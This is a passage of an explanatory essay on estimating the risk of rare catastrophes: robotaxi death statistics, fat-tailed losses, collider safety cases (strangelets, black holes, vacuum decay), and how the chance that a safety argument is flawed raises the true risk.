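Independent researchers also find a large benefit. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The reports included no fatal crashes.

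The mileage provides much less evidence about deaths. If no deaths had occurred in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Even a fleet with a true death rate 80% below that of human drivers would have had about a 45% chance of at least one death over this distance.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles or so, and notes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In one, according to the report filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, a motorcycle hit the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 serious crashes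 between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 and mentions only one death, the motorcyclist's.

If the count was still two at the end of June 2026, the 95% upper bound is 6.3 divided by 271.3 million miles, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is about twice the death rate for human drivers, but Waymo's true rate could also be far below the human rate. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it does not report them separately. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University whom Zipper interviewed, estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

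Another of Zipper's interviewees, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divides the miles by the deaths and finds Waymo's record worse than the human average of about one death per 80 million miles. Two fatal crashes are too few to support that conclusion, because a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have at least two over 127 million miles nearly half the time.

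The national death rate and Raifman's figure for Waymo also use different units. The national rate counts each death once over everyone's miles, whereas Raifman's figure attributes to Waymo every death in a crash that involved one of its cars. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has had a crash in 100 miles. Other complications favour Waymo. Koopman points out that about half its mileage in California is without passengers, so fewer people are in the cars to be hurt.

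Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes can reasonably be expected to kill fewer people. Waymo adds that when it simulated real fatal crashes from one Arizona city, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had caused these crashes, and driverless cars can fail in ways that humans do not. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a rival company, pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. In April 2026, as Understanding AI describes, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

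The amount of driving needed also depends on what an assessor believes before the road test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, considered an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. This assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% sure of this hundredfold advantage needs 476 million. A good average record for injuries may strengthen such a belief, but the assessor still has to explain why that record is evidence about fatal failures.

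### Fat tails

A good average record can also come from a technology that does harm on average. Suppose each use of a technology gains 1 unit, except that with probability one in a million it loses 100 million units. The average result per use is

0.999999 × 1 − 0.000001 × 100,000,000 ≈ −99

Now suppose a company tries it 100,000 times.

| Losses in 100,000 uses | Probability | Average result per use |
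|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | +1 |
| One | 9.0% | About −999 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | About −1,999 or worse |

About nine companies in ten would see only gains. None of the possible sample averages is close to the true figure of −99. They match it only when averaged over all the samples that could have occurred, including the few that contain a disaster.

By the rule of three, 100,000 uses without a loss give a 95% upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the probability of a loss per use. If each loss is 100 million units, the upper bound on the average loss is about 3,000 units per use. The data are therefore compatible with a small average gain and with an average loss thousands of times larger. To estimate the average loss to within about 20%, the company would need to see about 96 losses, or around 96 million uses.

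A distribution has a fat tail when one extreme event can outweigh the sum of all the others. Human height does not have a fat tail, so adding the tallest person alive to a sample of 1,000 people barely changes the average. In the example, a single loss cancels the gains from 100 million uses.

Mathematicians usually reserve the term for distributions with no largest possible loss. Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds x units is 1/x^1.1 for every x above 1. The average loss is 11 units, but half of all losses are below 1.9 and about 93% are below the average. Someone who has seen a few dozen losses will probably underestimate the average, and may see nothing unusual in the data.

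Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, so road deaths add up fairly steadily. Driverless cars share software, so one fault could cause many deaths at once. Suppose a faulty update killed 300 people in one day. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers cause 300 deaths in about 27.5 billion miles, roughly a hundred times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Even if Waymo's cars caused no other deaths, they would need to drive that far to match the human death rate. Nobody has shown that such an update is likely, but we can't tell how unlikely it is from millions of miles driven with earlier versions of the software. Zipper reports Koopman's suggestion that companies restart their safety record after each major update.

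### When average benefit is enough

Many harms strike one person at a time, and society can recover from them. For these, average benefit is usually the right test. A regulator who insisted on a trial of 3 million people before approving a vaccine would leave everyone else exposed to the disease during the trial. Waymo makes a similar argument for driverless cars, citing a RAND model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

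Monitoring after release can then find harms that were too rare to appear in the trials, because wide use provides millions of observations that no company could afford to collect beforehand. Such monitoring led the CDC to suspend RotaShield within a year, and it revealed the clotting within a few months of the first AstraZeneca vaccinations. Kalra and Paddock doubt that any method can establish the safety of driverless cars before release, so they recommend pilot schemes and rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as evidence arrives.

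This argument is strong for vaccines and ordinary crashes, but monitoring works only if the harm appears while most people are still unexposed. Both vaccine reactions usually began within weeks of a dose, so doctors could connect them to the vaccine and regulators could act. If the clots had taken two years to form, governments would have vaccinated most adults before anyone saw the first case.

The first failure must also be small enough to survive. Before releasing new software, Waymo relies on a safety case rather than treating its crash statistics as proof that its cars are safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

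## Did physicists show that colliders could not destroy the Earth?

If a particle collider destroyed the Earth, nobody could correct the mistake, so the argument for its safety has to be good enough before anyone switches it on. Wartime physicists faced the same problem when they asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

Scientists at Los Alamos feared that the heat of an atomic explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that the hot air would radiate away. The losses were larger, so the reaction would die out. They also considered hydrogen in clouds of steam from the oceans and judged it even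 less dangerous.

As Kent notes, however, they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

Compton's figure of three in a million comes from an interview he gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, which American Weekly printed in 1959. Bethe thought it "far, far too large", because a bomb could not plausibly create the necessary conditions. Kent points out that Compton seems never to have corrected Buck's account, and infers that Compton did consider a risk of about that size the most that was acceptable.

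### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter about whether the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He mentioned another speculative danger, the strangelet, but called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that questions about RHIC's safety still spread through the media, and that Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a report.

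RHIC collides gold nuclei. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Theorists have speculated that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A small lump of this strange matter is called a strangelet, and nobody has observed one.

A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb an ordinary nucleus, which has a positive charge. The strangelet would then capture electrons until it was negative again and attract the next nucleus. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how the growing strangelet might sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet would be harmless on Earth because it would repel nuclei.

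The Brookhaven committee listed four conditions for a disaster: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to produce one, and its most stable form would have to be negatively charged. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, judged all four unlikely. For example, surface effects should make small lumps unstable, and both models and data suggested that collisions at RHIC's energy were less likely to produce strangelets than lower-energy ones. They concluded that theory alone excluded any danger, but they also looked for evidence in nature.

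### The evidence from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles, including heavy nuclei, that travel at close to the speed of light. They have struck the Moon for billions of years. Busza and colleagues estimated that about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei had occurred on its surface, whereas RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. If RHIC were likely to make even one dangerous strangelet, the collisions on the Moon should have made about 10^17 of them, but the Moon still exists.

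Dar and colleagues identified a flaw in the comparison. RHIC fires two beams at each other, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it produces would move at high speed and may break up against other nuclei before it can stop and grow. In the worst case, strangelets form only at rest relative to the colliding pair. All of the strangelets made at RHIC would then survive, but practically none of those made on the Moon would, so the Moon's continued existence would not be evidence that RHIC is safe.

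Busza and colleagues thought this worst case unrealistic and used a milder model, in which as few as one in 10 million of the strangelets produced on the Moon survive. The resulting bound depends on which natural collisions count as equivalent to gold striking gold. In a revised version, they took into account that strangelets could also break up at RHIC, which made the bounds ten times tighter.

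| Natural collisions taken as equivalent | Bound on the risk over ten years, first version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, below RHIC's energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, below RHIC's energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound | No useful bound |

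Dar and colleagues looked for natural collisions that avoid the problem of speed. Occasionally two cosmic rays meet head-on in space, and a strangelet from such a collision could be slow enough to survive. It would come to rest in the gas between the stars and might end up in a new star, which it would destroy in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. From that rate, Dar and colleagues calculated that a single RHIC collision has at most one chance in 10^19 of making a dangerous strangelet. With 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, the upper bound on the risk is 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years. For a slow process that might take up to a billion years to destroy the Earth, the bound is a hundred times higher.

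Both groups presented these numbers as reassurance. The first version of Busza and colleagues' report found "a comfortable margin of error" even under the assumptions that imply a bound of one in 10,000, and it found "ample reassurance" in cosmic rays generally. Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

That last statement misreads the bound. If the risk were 2 in a billion per year, RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet in 500 million years on average, and the chance that it would destroy the Earth in that time would be 63%. Busza and colleagues made a similar mistake when they described Dar and colleagues' limit as 10^8 times lower than safety required. A risk 10^8 times higher would give the same 63% chance within five years.

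Kent suspects that the enormous numbers misled the committee. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets that survived long enough to grow, and its chance of survival would be about e^(−10,000). But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, the Moon would have made only about one such strangelet and would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size. By the logic of the rule of three, a bound at 95% confidence would be three times higher, at 3 in 10,000.

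### What the bounds allow

Kent applied his test to these figures by asking whether you would go ahead if the true risk equalled the bound. About 6 billion people were alive at the time, so a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths. Busza and colleagues' weakest revised bound, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. By the same calculation, Compton's three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

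Kent thinks it is clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, perhaps through radiation. He argues that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing all 6 billion people, an expected 120 deaths, is at least as bad, because sensible people are averse to risk and 6 billion deaths are at least 6 billion times as bad as one.

Kent also compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm from a disposal site until it was below one in a million per year. Such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. If the limit for killing about five people is one in a million per year, the limit for killing 6 billion, with the same expected number of deaths, is about 10^-15 per year. Dar and colleagues' bound is about 2 million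 times higher. Kent roughly estimated that the limit falls to 10^-22 if the lives of future generations also count.

Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population to test whether the bound was reassuring by itself, and for that purpose the calculation is ordinary risk analysis. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, told New Scientist that the multiplication was "absurd". His objection would be fair if Kent had offered the result, 120 deaths, as a forecast, but Kent accepts that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right.

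The physicists' better reply was that nobody needed to rely on the bound alone. In their revised version, Busza and colleagues dropped the reassuring phrases and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They conceded that, in a worst-case analysis, observation alone gave no fully satisfactory limit, and they rested their case on the theoretical arguments. Kent allows that this case may be defensible, but objects that Brookhaven had publicised a different one, on which, as he understands it, the US government had partly relied when it let the experiments proceed. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

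The theory and the bounds cannot be treated as independent evidence, because the bounds also depend on theory. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examines ways the bounds could fail. Gold collisions might produce strangelets far more readily than iron collisions do. A strangelet might also last longer than a microsecond but less than a million years. One made at RHIC would then have time to start consuming the Earth, while one made in space would almost always decay before it reached a star. These possibilities are far-fetched, as is the disaster itself. If physicists are wrong about whether strangelets exist, they may also be wrong about how strangelets behave, so the theory and the bound could fail for the same reason.

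People at both laboratories also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent replies that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year because far more die of natural causes. He is more sympathetic to the argument that the benefits of physics might justify some risk, though anyone who makes it is no longer claiming that the risk is negligible.

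### Survivors can only observe survival

A failure-free record is good evidence only if someone could have recorded a failure. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) apply this to the Earth's survival. People can exist only in places that no catastrophe has destroyed, so they will always find that their planet has survived, however common catastrophes are. Even if some disaster sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would be in one of the rare regions that had escaped.

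The Moon's survival is doubtful evidence for the same reason. Dar and colleagues thought that a runaway conversion could end in an explosion like a supernova, and life on Earth would not have survived one on the Moon. Their own argument avoids this problem because it relies on distant stars, whose explosions people would have survived to see. Tegmark and Bostrom add that no other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, though this evidence is weaker if the disaster would have spread to Earth.

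Another speculative disaster would leave no such evidence. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a lower state that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that if colliders could create such a bubble, cosmic rays would have done so long ago. But nobody could see a bubble coming, so anyone who looks at the sky will find it intact, whether or not such bubbles have formed elsewhere.

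Tegmark and Bostrom's solution was to use the date at which the Earth formed. If bubbles destroy any given region after τ years on average, the chance that it lasts for t years is

e^(−t/τ)

When τ is short, few regions last long, so most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were less than 1.1 billion years, the chance of an observer being on a planet that formed so late would be below 0.1%. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years. Using the Brookhaven report's figure that nature triggers any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, they put the risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion per year.

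In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objected to an earlier version of this argument. If a danger begins only once a planet exists, planets that formed late have the same chance of lasting as planets that formed early, so we can learn nothing about the danger from the Earth's age. This objection is right for strangelets and black holes, but it does not apply to the decay of empty space, which would also have prevented planets from forming. The revised paper uses the formation date mainly for that case.

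Kent's doubts about the final figure are harder to answer. He points out that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven analysis supports a factor of only ten rather than 1,000. The bound would then be one in 10 billion per year. Even one in a trillion, which Tegmark and Bostrom call "reassuringly small", is a thousand times higher than the limit Kent derived from radiation policy.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

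The next machine was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In 1999 physicists had assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts the debate that followed. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make black holes if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 CERN reported that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theorists widely accept but nobody has observed. In 2004 a prominent theorist questioned that process, and CERN commissioned new work.

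Johnson sees signs in this history that the research started from its conclusion. John Ellis, who worked on CERN's 2008 safety report, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", and four of the report's five authors gave CERN as their affiliation. This is a good reason to examine the arguments closely instead of trusting the experts' word, but, as Johnson acknowledges, it does not show that the arguments are wrong.

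*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already caused collisions on Earth equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the planet, while a slower one made at the LHC might stay inside it and grow. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examined this possibility with a series of arguments, each of which assumes that the previous ones have failed.

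Physicists first argued that a black hole from the LHC should decay after about 10^-27 seconds. Theorists have derived Hawking radiation in several ways, and basic quantum theory also implies that a heavy object should break up into lighter particles unless a conservation law prevents it.

Even if all of this is wrong and the black holes are stable, most of them would start with an electric charge, since they would form from charged quarks. Ordinary electrical forces would stop a charged black hole inside the Earth even if it came from a cosmic ray, so the Earth would have collected many of them over billions of years without harm. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without decaying, yet both processes depend on similar quantum effects.

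Suppose the black holes are nevertheless both stable and neutral. In the theories that allow them, gravity is unusually strong at very short distances and returns to normal beyond a crossover distance. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would burn out before the black hole destroyed the Earth.

If the crossover distance is above about 1.5 nanometres, the evidence comes from white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Cosmic rays would have created black holes in them, and the black holes would have consumed the stars within a few thousand to about 80 million years. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. This range of crossover distances overlaps the earlier one between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so together they cover every possible distance. Giddings and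 Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a further check.

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg praise this structure because each argument would restore some of the assurance lost if the previous one failed. The white dwarf argument is especially useful because it relies mainly on how matter behaves at distances much larger than the black hole, where physicists have tested their theories well, so a mistake about Hawking radiation would not undermine it. It also avoids the problem of observation selection, since people on Earth would have survived the loss of distant white dwarfs. The arguments are not fully independent, because several need the same estimates of cosmic rays. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed the conclusion, and Johnson reports that Giddings and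 Mangano answered some of his points but not all.

The case against strangelets at the LHC is less solid. Dar and colleagues had noted that the safety margin from their supernova argument would be about 50,000 times smaller at the LHC, which implies a bound on the risk of roughly one in 1,000 over ten years, and they recommended better arguments. By 2008, Ellis and colleagues could use RHIC measurements that matched a simple model of how such collisions produce particles. According to the model, the LHC would be less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. The measurements are real evidence, but physicists could collect them only by running RHIC first.

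Physicists gave strong reasons to believe that the colliders were safe, particularly for black holes. They did not show that the risk was below an agreed limit, because no such limit existed. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but they did not estimate the chance that their own reasoning contained a mistake. A chance of error far too small to matter in ordinary physics could still be much larger than the limit of 10^-15 per year that Kent proposed.

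## What if the safety argument is wrong?

In a talk at Oxford in 2008, Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of black holes at the LHC, mentioned a probability of less than 10^-40. Johnson explains that this was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. The figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is right. Physicists make mistakes far more often than once in 10^40 arguments, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

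### The argument-failure formula

Argument failure occurs when a risk figure rests on a wrong theory, model or calculation. Analysts can allow for doubt about particular steps, but Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully account for the chance that it is flawed.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. People deciding whether to go ahead need P(X), which is

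P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks disaster unlikely, and again says one in 1,000. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

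A claim that disaster is impossible sets P(X|A) to zero but doesn't change the second term, P(X|¬A)P(¬A). The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. With the same estimates of P(¬A) and P(X|¬A), a reported risk of 10% would still be about 10%.

### The same sum in engineering

The calculation of the implant's risk from the engineer's 95% credence has the same form. It comes from Bishop and colleagues, who study software reliability and do not cite Ord and colleagues. The first row below is their example of a newly certified aircraft, and the other rows change one input at a time.

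| Claimed failure probability | Credence that the claim is true | Worst case if it is false | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 99% | One in 1,000 | One in 100,000 |
| One in a trillion | 99% | One in 1,000 | One in 100,000 |
| One in a million | 99% | One in 1,000 | One in 91,000 |
| One in a billion | 99.9% | One in 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in a billion | 99% | One in 10,000 | One in a million |

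Making the claim 1,000 times stronger barely changes the bound, and making it 1,000 times weaker raises the bound by only 10%. To lower the bound, engineers should either have someone check their assumptions or limit how badly the system can fail if those assumptions are wrong. Failure-free flights would gradually reduce the doubt, but that evidence won't exist yet when the first passengers fly.

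Bishop and colleagues also recommend fallback claims. Suppose the engineers can show that, even if the one-in-a-billion claim is false, there is a 90% chance that the failure probability is below one in a million. The chance of the worst case is then only 0.1%, and the bound falls from one in 100,000 to about one in a million.

The only difference between the two versions of the formula is that Bishop and colleagues consider whether the claimed figure is true, while Ord and colleagues consider whether the argument for it is sound. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case ignored the fact that people can only observe a history in which they survived. When they repaired the argument, they still found a very small risk. P(X|not A) averages over harmless flaws as well as fatal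 ones, so it may be far below the worst case.

### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually consider doubt about their model and the numbers they put into it. Ord and colleagues think this leaves out too much, and divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model of the relevant bodies and their movements, and then does the calculation. The theory and the model need only be accurate enough for the question. If an assessor is 99% sure of each part, given that any earlier parts hold, the probability that the whole argument is sound is about 97%.

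Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a failure of theory. Kelvin calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. He could not have allowed for heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered it yet. A calculation error destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones. Such errors can stay hidden. A standard search routine in the programming language Java had a bug for nine years that appeared only with very large lists.

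Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test the United States carried out at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

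In the usual account, which Ord and colleagues repeat, the designers understood the physics but left out the reactions of lithium-7, which then supplied most of the energy. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Calculations with modern Los Alamos computer codes showed that lithium-7 did not add very much to the yield, and a colleague at the Livermore weapons laboratory got similar results with different codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but think the real cause may never be fully understood.

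Castle Bravo still shows that experts can be wrong by a factor of two when lives depend on the answer. But nobody can now say for certain which part of the argument failed, and the wrong explanation circulated for decades, even inside Los Alamos. The three parts are a useful checklist for reviewers, though an error may be hard to classify even after it has caused harm.

### How often arguments fail

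To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

The raw retraction rate is now much higher. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, analysed more than 107 million papers. Journals had retracted about 0.12% of those published in 2021, and the rate had been doubling about every 5.6 years.

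Many retractions are for fraud, which tells us little about honest mistakes in a safety report. Ord and colleagues relied on a study in which unintentional error accounted for 62% of retractions. Most later studies contradict that finding, according to *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*. Error accounted for only 21% of 2,047 retracted biomedical papers in a 2012 count cited in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*, and *Retractions in Rheumatology* gives 15% for that field. If a fifth of the recent retractions were for error, about one paper in 4,000 would have been retracted for that reason. The rate of serious flaws is surely higher, because journals miss or ignore many of them. Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, told the US Congress in April 2026 that retractions "do not happen as often as they should".

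Searching papers directly for mistakes gives much higher rates. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) checked 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues with GPT-5, which flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had at least one that might change a result or mislead a reader. Human experts confirmed 83% of a sample of the flagged mistakes, most of them minor. Other models are less reliable at this. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models flagged "clear errors" in most of the papers they checked, but a manual review of 30 papers found only two plausible cases of more than a minor slip.

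Ord and colleagues estimated how often people make arithmetic errors by looking at hospitals, where studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time. They thought an error rate of one in 1,000 simple calculations was reasonable for risk analysts, who have more time to check their work. Longer arguments have more places for errors to occur. Dar and colleagues' argument against a strangelet catastrophe has about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. At one in 1,000 per step, it would be 3%.

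Johnson borrows similar error rates for the LHC safety argument and suggests a one in 100 or one in 10 chance that it is wrong. The higher figure comes from a finding that about 11% of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. Johnson treats the 11% as a share of articles, but it is a share of individual results, and most of the flaws were rounding or copying errors.

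None of these rates transfers well to safety reports. A nurse on a busy ward makes different mistakes from a team of physicists who have a year to do their work, and most errors don't change a paper's conclusion. But a safety report may involve dozens of unfamiliar steps, and its writers may want a particular answer.

A European project came closer to measuring the reliability of safety reports. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares seven professional teams' analyses of the same ammonia storage plant. Six of the teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. Their estimates at first differed by up to four orders of magnitude, partly because the teams had assumed different lengths of pipe. After they agreed on such details, the highest estimate for each accident was still 6 to 14,000 times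 the lowest, though the ratio was 100 or less for seven of the accidents.

The teams disagreed most about how often the connection that unloads ammonia from trucks would break. One team expected a break about once in 500 years and another about once in 7 million. Whatever the true frequency is, at least one team was wrong by a factor of more than 100. The team that estimated once in 500 years had included causes such as a truck moving off by accident, and had to guess how common they were. Lauridsen and colleagues call its estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but it might be the most accurate of the six if trucks do sometimes move off while still connected.

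The six teams largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, so their reports could still help a plant manager decide what to fix first.

Predicting how far the gas would spread is also difficult. Between 2021 and 2024, according to ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*, 21 groups modelled ammonia releases from old field trials. Their predictions varied by up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements, according to a summary from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation. Most models performed acceptably with appropriate inputs, but teams using the same model usually got different answers.

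### The LHC calculation

Ord and colleagues used the formula to ask what the LHC's defenders would have to believe. A probability p of killing 6.5 billion people is at least as bad as 6.5 billion × p certain deaths. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015

If the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues stress that the numbers are illustrative, but they consider such a low value "overly bold" without a substantial argument for it. They conclude that the safety report should not be the final word.

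A defender of the LHC could probably supply such an argument. A mistake about white dwarfs, for example, would not matter if the LHC cannot make black holes or if they decay at once. Someone who thinks there is a one in 100 chance that the LHC will make black holes, and a one in 100 chance that any it made would be stable, would put the risk at no more than 0.01% even if the white dwarf argument were mistaken. Ord and colleagues could fairly reply that this is the kind of argument they asked for, and that somebody needs to write it down and check it too.

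Perhaps no argument can show that a risk meets a much stricter limit. With the same one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, Kent's limit of 10^-15 per year would require P(X|not A) to be below one in 100 billion.

### Objections

The formula is of little use if nobody can know P(X|not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea of its value for the LHC. They argue, though, that even crude estimates show when a report's figure is too low to take at face value. Bishop and colleagues replace the unknown value with the worst one that the assessor finds plausible. But if the assessor cannot rule out a value of 1, meaning that disaster is certain if the argument is flawed, then a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the risk, however far-fetched the disaster. The formula identifies the number that a defender of the activity has to justify, but failure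 to justify it does not prove that the activity is dangerous.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument is as likely to lower the risk as to raise it, but answer that when a report gives one in a billion, practically any other value is higher. This shows that the correction is upward, but not how large it is. If P(X|not A) were one in 10 million, a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw would raise the one in a billion estimate by only about 10%. The reply is weaker still when the report gives an upper bound, as Dar and colleagues did, because the true risk may be zero if the argument is sound, and the bound may already be larger than the risk from a flaw.

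Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do this, so disaster seems just as likely if you hold on to it, and the two risks cancel. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed made a similar joke about the LHC, telling the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance it would make dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man because critics had a specific mechanism in mind, namely black holes, which published theories implied the LHC might make.

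That is a good answer to the dragons, but it depends heavily on what counts as a plausible mechanism, and people can invent mechanisms faster than physicists can refute them. A supporter of the collider could also abuse the cancelling argument by claiming that the collider's discoveries might one day save humanity, which would balance the risk. To reject that claim, a critic has to compare two speculative stories, and the formula does not help with that.

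The reasoning applies to itself as well, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. They suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The result is

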